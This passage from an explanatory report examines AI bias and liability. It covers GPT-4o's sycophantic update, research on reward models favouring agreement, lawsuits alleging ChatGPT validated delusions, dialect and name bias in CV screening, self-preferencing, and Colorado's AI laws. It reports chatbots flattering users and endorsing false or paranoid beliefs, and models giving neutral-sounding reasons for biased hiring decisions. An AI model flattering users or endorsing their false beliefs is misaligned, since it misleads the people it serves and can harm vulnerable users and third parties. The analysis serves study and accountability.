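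A similar calculation shows how a new signal could weaken an old one, as OpenAI described. Suppose the primary signal scores the candid answer 0.30 higher and user feedback scores the flattering answer 0.20 higher. If user feedback carries 20% of the total weight, the candid answer leads by 0.20, and training with a τ of 0.1 cuts flattery from 50% to 12%. If user feedback carries 50%, the candid answer leads by only 0.05, and flattery falls only to 38%. At 70%, flattery rises to 62%. Raising the weight on user feedback from 20% to 50% would therefore roughly triple the rate of flattery, but an engineer who checked only which answer scored higher would miss the change, because the candid answer leads in both cases.

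### How strongly people favour agreement

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had found signs of this preference before OpenAI's update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five gave warmer feedback on writing that the user claimed to like, and they often abandoned correct answers when the user asked whether they were sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

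To look for a cause, the researchers had a language model describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, then checked which features predicted the answer that human raters chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive, but no single feature changed the probability that raters would choose an answer by more than about six percentage points. The 55% in the worked example is therefore plausible. But raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

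The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 was less reliable. When a user stated a misconception, it scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it did the reverse 45% of the time. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so approval was not its only source.

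Shapira and colleagues looked for the same fault in publicly available reward models. For each question on which a user had suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies and kept the one with the highest score. Optimising harder, by choosing from more replies, increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others.

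The newest test found only a slight preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, examined three collections of human preferences. A language model rated how far each answer validated the user and, separately, whether the user's claim deserved it. Preferred answers were more agreeable than rejected ones more often than the reverse, but ties were the most common result. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a set from Anthropic's paid crowdworkers, 8.6 in votes by visitors to the public site Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has judgments from people in five countries.

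Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak, but the arithmetic above suggests that a weak preference can matter. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52.5% of the time in the third. The table uses the worked example's assumptions to show how often a model that initially gave the agreeable answer 50% of the time would give it after training on such preferences.

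| Raters choose the agreeable answer | τ = 1 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% of the time | 52.5% | 62% | 73% |
| 55% of the time | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 59% of the time | 59% | 86% | 97% |

These figures overstate the problem, because much of the agreement was appropriate. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. Where the user was wrong, the results differed between collections. For mistaken claims about morality or personal relationships, the difference in favour of agreement was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, 3.4 among Anthropic's crowdworkers and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Training would therefore reward false reassurance if a developer used the Chatbot Arena data, but slightly discourage it if the developer used Community Alignment.

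Sycophancy also has causes other than raters. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. In a separate experiment, they trained a small model with an automated judge whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model whose judge was told to play those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. A company could therefore stop training on human approval and still produce a sycophantic chatbot.

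### What OpenAI could have foreseen

Foresight matters in a negligence case, though it is not part of the disparate impact test. By April 2025, OpenAI had good reason to expect that users would favour responses that agreed with them. Sharma and colleagues had published their results 18 months earlier, and two of the five models they tested were OpenAI's. OpenAI's guidelines warned against sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o.

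In OpenAI's defence, the size of the effect was harder to predict than its direction. Each change had passed its own test, and OpenAI expected the combination to be fairly subtle. A company that held back every release that made a tester vaguely uneasy would release very little. But a company that suspects the direction of an effect can test for its size, and OpenAI had no test for this one. Two days of ordinary use revealed the problem, so a modest test designed to look for it probably would have too.

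### Whether users' approval justified the signal

OpenAI could argue, as its version of business necessity, that it needs to know what users want, and that users wanted this. Thumbs ratings are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. There is also a case for letting adults choose the kind of conversation they enjoy, and a company that overrides its users' preferences for their own good needs a better reason than its own taste.

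But the A/B test was poor evidence of need. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and the company had just trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model trained to win approval will do well on a test of approval, whether or not it has become more useful. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in their evaluators "rather than actually improving the responses".

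OpenAI said it wanted ChatGPT to help people explore ideas and make decisions. Someone who asks whether a business plan is sound may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant, but that answer doesn't help them decide whether to invest. Users' approval right after an answer was a convenient proxy for usefulness, much as cost was for medical need. ChatGPT had also run without the new signal until that week, so the service didn't need it, except perhaps to become more popular.

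### The cost of a less sycophantic chatbot

OpenAI already had one alternative, the previous version. Switching back meant giving up whatever extra approval the newer version had gained in the A/B test. The company has not said how much that was, but it accepted the loss within days. That speed would help OpenAI under a refusal requirement like Title VII's, but not against a claim based on a reasonable alternative design.

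Other options would have kept the approval signal. The simplest is to give it less weight, as in the example of mixed signals. Sharma and colleagues tested another. They had a model write 4,096 deliberately sycophantic replies to each misconception, added a request for truthful answers to the conversation before the reward model scored it, and kept the reply with the highest score. The request made the chosen replies somewhat more truthful, but far less so than an ideal reward model that always preferred the truth. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen reply was still sycophantic about 75% of the time with the ordinary reward model, compared with about 25% with the ideal one.

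Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, meaning the one that keeps the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced. It subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the worked example the amount is 0.20, which cancels the raters' preference and leaves flattery at its starting rate of 50%. They did not test how the correction would affect the model's usefulness.

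Penalising a chatbot only for agreeing with users who are wrong is difficult, because the developer needs software that can detect both the agreement and the user's error. Such software makes mistakes, and a model trained against it may learn to agree in ways it misses, for instance by leaving out an objection. Penalising all agreement would be easier but would make the chatbot argue with people who are right. Training models to be warmer could also make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

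A developer can also collect different data. Community Alignment contains almost no overall preference for agreement, which suggests that this preference depends heavily on whom a company asks and how. The three collections also differ in the questions people asked and the models that answered, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. OpenAI had the means to use any of these methods, and a test for sycophancy would have shown whether any of them worked.

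### Raters and users who reward flattery

Raters and users are part of the cause, because training could not have amplified agreement if people hadn't rewarded it. But they have much less control over the result than the developer does. A paid rater answers the question the developer asks. Anthropic's crowdworkers had to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves, which invites them to judge answers as the user would. In one of Sharma and colleagues' experiments, raters without internet access became less reliable at choosing the truthful answer as the misconceptions got harder. A developer can change the instructions, let raters check facts, or audit their choices before training on them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes such an audit, on the premise that a reward model can absorb raters' biases and training can then amplify them.

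ChatGPT's users have even less reason to consider the wider effect of their clicks. Someone who clicks thumbs-up after a comforting answer is reacting to that answer, not judging how the chatbot should treat a stranger with paranoid beliefs. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias will be greatest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because people who hold a false belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. They have not tested this, but if they are right, OpenAI added the type of feedback most likely to favour agreement, since ChatGPT's users rate answers to their own prompts.

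OpenAI wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". This is fair, because only the company could see all the feedback, decide how much weight to give it and test the result. A user bears more responsibility after telling the chatbot to agree with everything or ignoring repeated warnings. Even then, the user's choices do not excuse the company for harm to someone who never used the chatbot.

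### Lawsuits over GPT-4o's agreeableness

People who say ChatGPT harmed them or their relatives have sued OpenAI over GPT-4o in general, not only the version it withdrew. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the parents allege the company had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm. On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve.

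Seven more suits followed in November. The plaintiffs' lawyers allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). If internal documents confirm this, they would be much stronger evidence of foresight than the testers' comments on the April update.

In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft. Police say that her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself that August. The estate alleges that ChatGPT "validated a user's paranoid delusions about his own mother" (Fortune, 2025). Adams was not the user, so an argument about user choice doesn't apply to her. The deaths came three months after OpenAI had written that sycophancy could raise concerns about mental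 health, so the company can't easily say that the general danger was unknown. The estate still has to prove that the version Soelberg used was defective and that it contributed to the killing.

On February 3, 2026, a California court consolidated twelve cases in San Francisco for pretrial proceedings. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the common allegation that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous because it reinforces delusions, endorses suicidal thoughts and gives people information about how to harm themselves. Only the first two concern agreeableness. A chatbot could give dangerous information without flattering anyone, and a jury might find that this information, rather than the reward for approval, caused a death.

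In April Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a related federal suit in favour of the state cases, because those would not resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

The plaintiff in a Florida case alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This is a good defence against the claim that the company should have stopped a particular man, but a weaker one against a claim about design, because a manufacturer can foresee that a product will injure some of its users without knowing which ones. Lawyers for one of the families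 in the California cases make a similar argument, calling the son's death a foreseeable consequence of releasing a poorly tested product to so many people, according to Tech Justice Law, which brought many of the suits.

State governments have since sued too. Florida filed in June 2026, and on October 14 the attorneys general of eight more states filed separate suits that share large passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were not, which depends less on proving what caused any one death. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement and dependency. OpenAI's own accounts partly support this, since the company considered patterns of use before releasing the April update. But they also describe OpenAI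 misreading its users' approval and reversing course within days, which falls short of intending to make people dependent.

No court has yet decided how to divide fault between a chatbot's maker and its users. A lawyer quoted in Crowell & Moring's *California cases to watch in 2026* called such litigation untested. Four more private suits reached the San Francisco court in October, one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* reported that the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

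## Language models trained to predict the next word

Before OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' approval, it trained the model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, rewards only accurate prediction, so a model that does it well will also reproduce the skew in the text it learned from. Employers now use such models to read CVs, which pretraining was never designed for. This makes it harder than in the earlier cases to tell which decision produced a skew and who made it.

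### From frequencies in the text to words on the screen

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a text of N tokens, pretraining searches for the settings θ that minimise

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁)

Here p_θ is the probability the model gives to the token *w*ᵢ that came next, given the tokens before it. The loss is low when the model gives high probabilities to what the writers wrote.

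Suppose that in the training text "he" follows "the engineer said" 60% of the time and "she" follows it 40% of the time. If the model gives "he" a probability of *p*, its average loss at this point is

−0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6/*p* = 0.4/(1 − *p*), so the loss is lowest at *p* = 0.6. It is 0.673 there, compared with 0.693 for a model that gives the two words equal probability and 0.984 for one that gives "he" 90%. Training therefore moves the model towards the frequency in the text, and penalises it for exaggerating the skew as well as for removing it.

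The exaggeration can arise after training. A trained model produces only probabilities, and a separate decoding rule turns them into words. The engineer will be "he" 60% of the time if the rule draws words at random according to their probabilities, but every time if it always picks the most likely word. Many systems can be set between these two extremes with a temperature, T. The system raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. The engineer is then "he" 69% of the time at a T of 0.5, and 88% at 0.2.

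In a yes-or-no decision, the decoding rule, which turns the model's probabilities into an answer, can exaggerate or hide a difference in those probabilities. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 52% for a CV with one name and 48% for the same CV with another. An employer that takes the most likely answer will always interview the first applicant and never the second. If the probabilities are 90% and 80%, it will interview both, and an auditor who sees only the answers will find no difference.

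Image generators work differently, but they can also turn a majority into nearly everyone. According to *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, men hold 73.2% of chief executive posts at US hospitals. All 100 chief executives generated by DALL-E were men, as were 96 of Midjourney's 100 and 68 of Imagen's. The distortion can also shrink a majority. Only 9.4% of chief nursing officers are men, but 46 of the 100 that DALL-E generated were men.

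### Text that misrepresents the workforce

A model that reproduces its training text perfectly can still be wrong about the world. US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women. But *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that online images and videos show women as younger than men, and that nine language models trained on internet text associate women with youth.

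They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write 34,560 CVs for 54 occupations, changing only the applicant's name and occupation. The women it invented were 1.6 years younger than the men on average and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. When the model scored the CVs out of 100, older applicants did better, and older men gained most.

The effect on scores was small. Each extra year of age raised a man's score about 0.04 points more than a woman's, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Young women also scored higher than young men. The model was grading CVs it had invented, so the experiment doesn't show how it would grade real ones. The finding about ages is more reliable and is relevant to the claim that a model's unaltered output is truthful. The section on Colorado's AI law covers that claim.

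### Dialect, and what post-training left in place

The best-known evidence of a racial skew from pretraining concerns dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers of different dialects. They gave 12 models tweets in African American English and standard American English and asked about the people who wrote them, without mentioning race. Some tweets were paired across the dialects by meaning, and others were unrelated.

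The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid" and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In another, where the defendant had committed murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. No court decides cases this way, so these figures measure an association in the models rather than a likely outcome.

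The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the comparison of two older models is still useful. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on human feedback and its predecessor, GPT-3, without it. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the average favourability of the models' adjectives rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5, on a scale from −2 to 2. When they used dialect instead, the average rose only from −1.15 to −1.03. Post-training seems to have removed the prejudice that people had thought to look for. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets had no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. The two models may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback.

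Later models still react to dialect. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six models labelled the sentiment of posts in both dialects. The label changed with the dialect for 13% to 48% of posts, depending on the model, even after the researchers excluded posts whose label changed just from being translated back and forth.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three post-trained models to rate tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. All three rated standard English more favourably than dialect, and the gap usually grew when a model saw the standard and dialect versions of a tweet together. For DeepSeek-V3, the standardised gap grew by an average of 52%. An employer that asks a model to compare applicants, instead of rating them one at a time, could therefore increase the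 skew without changing the model.

The researchers also trained one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, to give each pair of tweets the same ratings. This narrowed the gap for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but widened it for others. The results were no better in side-by-side comparisons.

### CV audits that point in different directions

Audits that signal race through names have mostly found the opposite skew in recent models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications to real job postings. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the applicant's name was distinctively Black or distinctively white. The models answered "yes" or "no" to offering an interview, and the researchers always took the most likely answer.

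GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2023 model tested, chose white applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black applicants. This gap is slightly larger than the 1.6-point gap in a field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large US companies. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white applicants, and nine favoured Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, whereas ten of the 12 later models tested for this favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

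Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the skew. This is plausible, since the reversal appears in models from several companies, but they did not compare any model before and after post-training. A single model is also weak evidence about all the models released in 2023.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that the models they tested showed more bias when the hiring task was more realistic. With a simple prompt that warned against discrimination, the models showed little bias. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female applicants, even though the prompts still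 contained one of four warnings against bias. When the models explained their decisions, they gave neutral-sounding reasons.

If a model selects half of the favoured group for interview, a 3-point gap gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.94 and a 12-point gap gives 0.76. At that rate, the four-fifths rule would not flag any of the racial gaps that Gao and colleagues found, but it could flag the largest one in the realistic prompts. Title VII also protects white and male applicants, so the fact that a skew disadvantages them is no defence.

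The most recent audit found almost no racial skew. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five newer models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medicine. The models rated applications, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 points, and the margin of error ruled out a gap much above half a point. Being listed first raised a candidate 0.11 places in the rankings, an effect comparable to or larger than any racial effect on the same measure.

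These results conflict less than they seem to. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with simple prompts. Newer models may also be less biased, but neither study tested them with the company descriptions that produced the large gaps.

The conflict between the name and dialect results probably has a different cause. Names are an obvious sign of race, and developers have had years of published name tests to train against. Dialect is a less obvious sign, and if Hofmann and colleagues are right, developers had not trained models to ignore it. A model could then favour an applicant with a distinctively Black name but mark down a cover letter in African American English. An employer that tested only names would conclude that its system was safe for Black applicants.

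Models can also detect when they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them four identical applications under different names, the models ranked them equally every time. When asked what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also ranked applicants equally when the only difference was a hobby or neighbourhood, so the equal rankings may be the right response to otherwise identical applications rather than a sign that the models hide a preference during tests.

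### A preference for machine-written text

Job applicants increasingly use language models to write the CVs that employers' models read. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several models produce their own versions of 2,245 CVs that people had written before such tools were common. Most of the models preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. Their measure of this bias ranged from 67% to 82% for the major models.

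In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. For example, a 10% chance of being shortlisted would rise to between 12% and 16%.

Models might favour machine-written text because it is better. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) compared models' choices with people's. When choosing between products, GPT-4 picked the one with a GPT-4 description in up to 88% of cases, while human raters preferred that description 28% of the time. For summaries of scientific papers, the figures were 77% and 60%, so the model may have been responding partly to better writing. The human raters were a small group of research assistants, and the models were older.

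Disparate impact law covers this skew only if it falls more heavily on a protected group. That could happen if, for example, older applicants use language models less, but neither study tested whether they do. Xu and colleagues found that employers can reduce the problem themselves. Telling the model to ignore who wrote a CV, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced its preference for its own text over human writing by 17% to 63%.

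### Why confident errors are predictable

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces language models' skew towards confident answers to two objectives, one in pretraining and one in the tests that developers use to compare finished models.

A language model may be asked for a person's birthday that it has never seen. People who write about birthdays usually give a date and seldom write that they don't know it, so the best prediction is to spread the probability over all 365 dates. The date the decoding rule picks will be wrong 364 times out of 365, but it will read like any other fact.

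Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result. A model's probabilities can be used to sort true statements from plausible false ones. If half the statements are true and half are false, then, roughly and under certain conditions, the model's error rate when it writes will be at least twice its error rate when it sorts. The model can only guess at birthdays it has never seen, so it sorts half of them wrongly and will write nearly all of them wrongly.

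They also estimate how often this will happen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many are missing from the text, much as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to find new ones. Kalai and Vempala (2023) made an earlier version of the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They noted that it gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear repeatedly, as references to books and articles tend to, so invented references need another explanation.

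Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns none. A developer that selects models by such scores will favour those that guess.

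Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. At 30% confidence, the expected score from guessing is 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points, so the model should abstain. At 95% confidence, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer.

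Errors are predictable in a model that has only been pretrained, but a developer can train it further to abstain. This weakens the defence that errors are inherent in the technology. A single developer has a reason to hesitate, though, since its model would score lower than its rivals' on the existing tests. Changing those tests would take cooperation from the people who run them.

### Which practice caused the skew

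If a claimant has to name the particular practice that caused an unequal effect, they could point to at least five parts of a system that screens CVs with a language model.

| Element | Who usually controls it | Can an outsider test its effect separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word objective | Developer | No, because language models generally share it |
| Training text | Developer | No, without the text and the means to retrain the model |
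| Post-training | Developer | Only if the developer releases versions from before and after it |
| Decoding rule | Deployer, within the options the developer offers | Yes, by changing the setting |
| Prompt and format | Deployer or its software supplier | Yes, by running the same applications again |

The next-word objective is the least likely cause of the skew. Models that share it have shown gaps between groups in opposite directions, so the objective alone can't explain any one of those gaps. The training text and the post-training are more likely causes, but a job applicant has no way to separate their effects. A court could therefore apply Title VII's exception for inseparable elements and treat the finished model as one employment practice.

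The prompt is different because anyone with access to the model can change it and measure the result. An employer could therefore argue that a claimant must challenge the prompt and the model separately. This argument could fail because, in the experiments with realistic prompts, the gap came from the combination of the two. The models had little bias without the company description, which could not have rejected anyone on its own.

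The practice is best described as the employer's use of a particular model, with particular instructions and settings, to screen job applicants. That use excluded the applicant, and a claimant can measure its effect from the outcomes. Testing the model, instructions and settings separately still helps decide who should fix the problem. A claim against the developer would need to identify something the developer did itself, such as releasing a model for use in hiring after tests showed that it marked down a dialect.

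### Necessity and alternatives without a single use

A developer can argue that a model learns language by predicting text, and that it can't learn a dialect without training on what people write in it and about it. There is some evidence for this, since the larger models that Hofmann and colleagues tested understood African American English better but also showed more prejudice against its speakers. But this argument justifies the objective without justifying the skew. If the need to produce useful text were enough to justify the skew, it would excuse almost anything a general-purpose model does.

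As with Workday's scores, business necessity depends on the particular job. A dialect penalty may be defensible when hiring a copy editor, who has to write standard English, but not when hiring a warehouse worker. None of these hiring audits measured whether the applicants a model chose would have done the job well, so they provide no evidence for or against business necessity.

An employer could switch to another model, provided it selects workers equally well, since some of the models that Gao and colleagues tested showed no significant racial gap. It could also have the model rate applicants separately instead of side by side, or vary the order in which the model sees them. Removing names is easy but doesn't fully solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks found that anonymous CVs still produced a gap when they mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college such as Morehouse.

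Their own solution changes the model's activations, the numbers inside the network. They averaged the activations for texts about people from each of two groups, and took the difference between the averages as the direction that represents race or sex. While the model read a CV, they moved its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. This reduced every gap to below 2.5 points and most to below 1 point. On a general knowledge test, performance fell by less than half a percent in two of the model families and by 1% to 3.7% in a third.

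This is good evidence that a less discriminatory alternative exists for race and sex as signalled by names or colleges. The researchers did not test the alternative on dialect, where the evidence for a workable remedy is weaker. It requires access to the model's internals, which an employer has if it runs an open model but not if it rents a closed one. For a closed model, only the developer could adopt it.

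### The developer's share and the deployer's

The case for holding the developer responsible is that it chooses the training text and the post-training, and a fault in either affects every company that uses the model. If post-training did reverse the skew on names, then developers can change how their models treat groups, and they can't easily dismiss the remaining skew as a reflection of society. The dialect problem has also been publicly known since 2024, so a developer that still doesn't test for it has little excuse.

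The developer's best defence is that it did not decide to use the model for hiring. Judge Lin's ruling in the Workday case depended on employers having delegated hiring functions to Workday. A developer that sells general access to a model may not know that an employer is screening applicants with it, and a software supplier may stand between them. It is hard to call the developer an employer's agent for a task it doesn't know about. The argument is much weaker if the developer advertises the model for recruitment.

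The case for holding the deployer responsible begins with that choice of use. The employer or its supplier also writes the prompt, decides whether the model compares applicants side by side and sets the cut-off. A developer can't test every company description in advance, but an employer can run its own prompt on a few hundred CVs with the names changed. Employment law already applies to the employer, and liability gives it a reason to test before rejecting anyone.

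That test would find a large gap on names but could miss a smaller one or a penalty for dialect, and a small employer may not know what else to look for. Even if the employer finds a problem, adding warnings to the prompt may not fix it. The employer can still stop using the model for that task, and it is reasonable to expect that once it knows. It has a much weaker duty to discover faults that only the developer has the data and expertise to find. A developer that knows of such a fault should at least tell its customers, since they can't otherwise decide whether the model is fit for the job.

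## Colorado's AI law and the federal claim that unaltered output is neutral

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to give developers and deployers separate legal duties to prevent discrimination by AI systems. The law never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, the Justice Department intervened against the state, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced it with an act that mainly requires companies to disclose how they use such systems. Federal officials also object to the replacement. They believe a company that adjusts a model's output to avoid unequal effects may be making the output less accurate and deceiving its customers.

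### Reasonable care under the 2024 law

The original law, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB 24-205* (2024), covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. It defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. The definition therefore included unintended effects, but only those that were already unlawful.

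Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination. A developer had to consider the uses it intended and contracted for, and document the risks for its customers. A deployer had to adopt a risk management policy, assess the system's impact regularly and tell people when it used the system to make a decision about them. If a company met the law's listed requirements, courts would presume it had used reasonable care unless the state attorney general proved otherwise.

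Colorado's law required companies to use reasonable care, which meant taking sensible precautions against skew they could have predicted. Disparate impact is a different test, under which a company can be liable for an unjustified unequal effect however careful it was. A vendor that trained a hiring tool on recruiters' past choices could hardly have called the resulting skew unforeseeable. A developer that tested thoroughly and still missed an obscure fault would probably have met its duty under Colorado's law, although that would not have helped the people its system rejected.

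### The lawsuit and the replacement

The law was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. Before then, xAI challenged it in federal court by suing Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in *xAI v. Weiser*. On April 27 the court put enforcement on hold while the case was pending, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

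The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not keep the duty of reasonable care, although some summaries suggest that it does. The phrase appears nowhere in the act. The table compares the two laws.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care, for developers and deployers | None beyond existing discrimination law |
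| What developers must tell deployers | Known or foreseeable risks of discrimination, among other things | Intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations and risks |
| What deployers must do | Manage risks and assess impact | Give notice, explain adverse decisions within 30 days and offer human review where commercially reasonable |

Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes the new duties on developers as less extensive. The change from foreseeable risks to known ones is especially important because it removes a reason for developers to test their models. A developer that has never tested its model for a penalty against a dialect doesn't know of one, so it has nothing to disclose.

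The new act lets rejected applicants correct factual errors in their data, though not a prediction or score. They can also ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to overrule the software and does not simply accept its output. But a reviewer who sees one application at a time will struggle to notice a skew that appears only across thousands.

The act also excludes advertising, search and content moderation, so it does not cover Facebook's delivery of job ads or the ranking of social media feeds. It excludes a general-purpose chatbot if no one markets or configures it for decisions of this kind and its usage policy forbids using it for them. Most health care providers in the state need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. The act's main targets are therefore hiring software like Workday's and the scores that lenders and landlords use.

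### Shared fault, unintended uses and void indemnities

Section 6-1-1707 of the new act sets out how developers and deployers share liability. Either can be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws when software materially influences an unlawful decision. This appears to settle whether an applicant can sue the software's maker under state law, a question Derek Mobley had to litigate under federal law.

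Courts must divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their "relative fault for the violation". Suppose a rejected applicant is owed $100,000, and a court finds the developer 70% at fault for its choice of target variable and the employer 30% at fault for using the scores unchecked. The developer would owe $70,000 and the employer $30,000. If the developer were bankrupt, the applicant would receive only $30,000, unless existing Colorado law made each company liable for the whole amount.

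The act does not define relative fault, and the idea is awkward to apply to disparate impact, which requires no one to be at fault. A court could look at which company controlled the cause of the skew, which knew about it, or which took fewer precautions. These tests could point to different companies, for example if a developer chose the target without knowing its effect, and an employer saw the effect in its own figures but could not change the target.

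A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used its system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. A company that sells general access to a language model would not be liable if an employer used it to screen CVs without the company's involvement. But because marketing counts as well as contracts, a developer that advertises its model to recruiters probably can't escape liability by prohibiting recruitment use in the contract. The deployer remains liable for its own conduct in either case.

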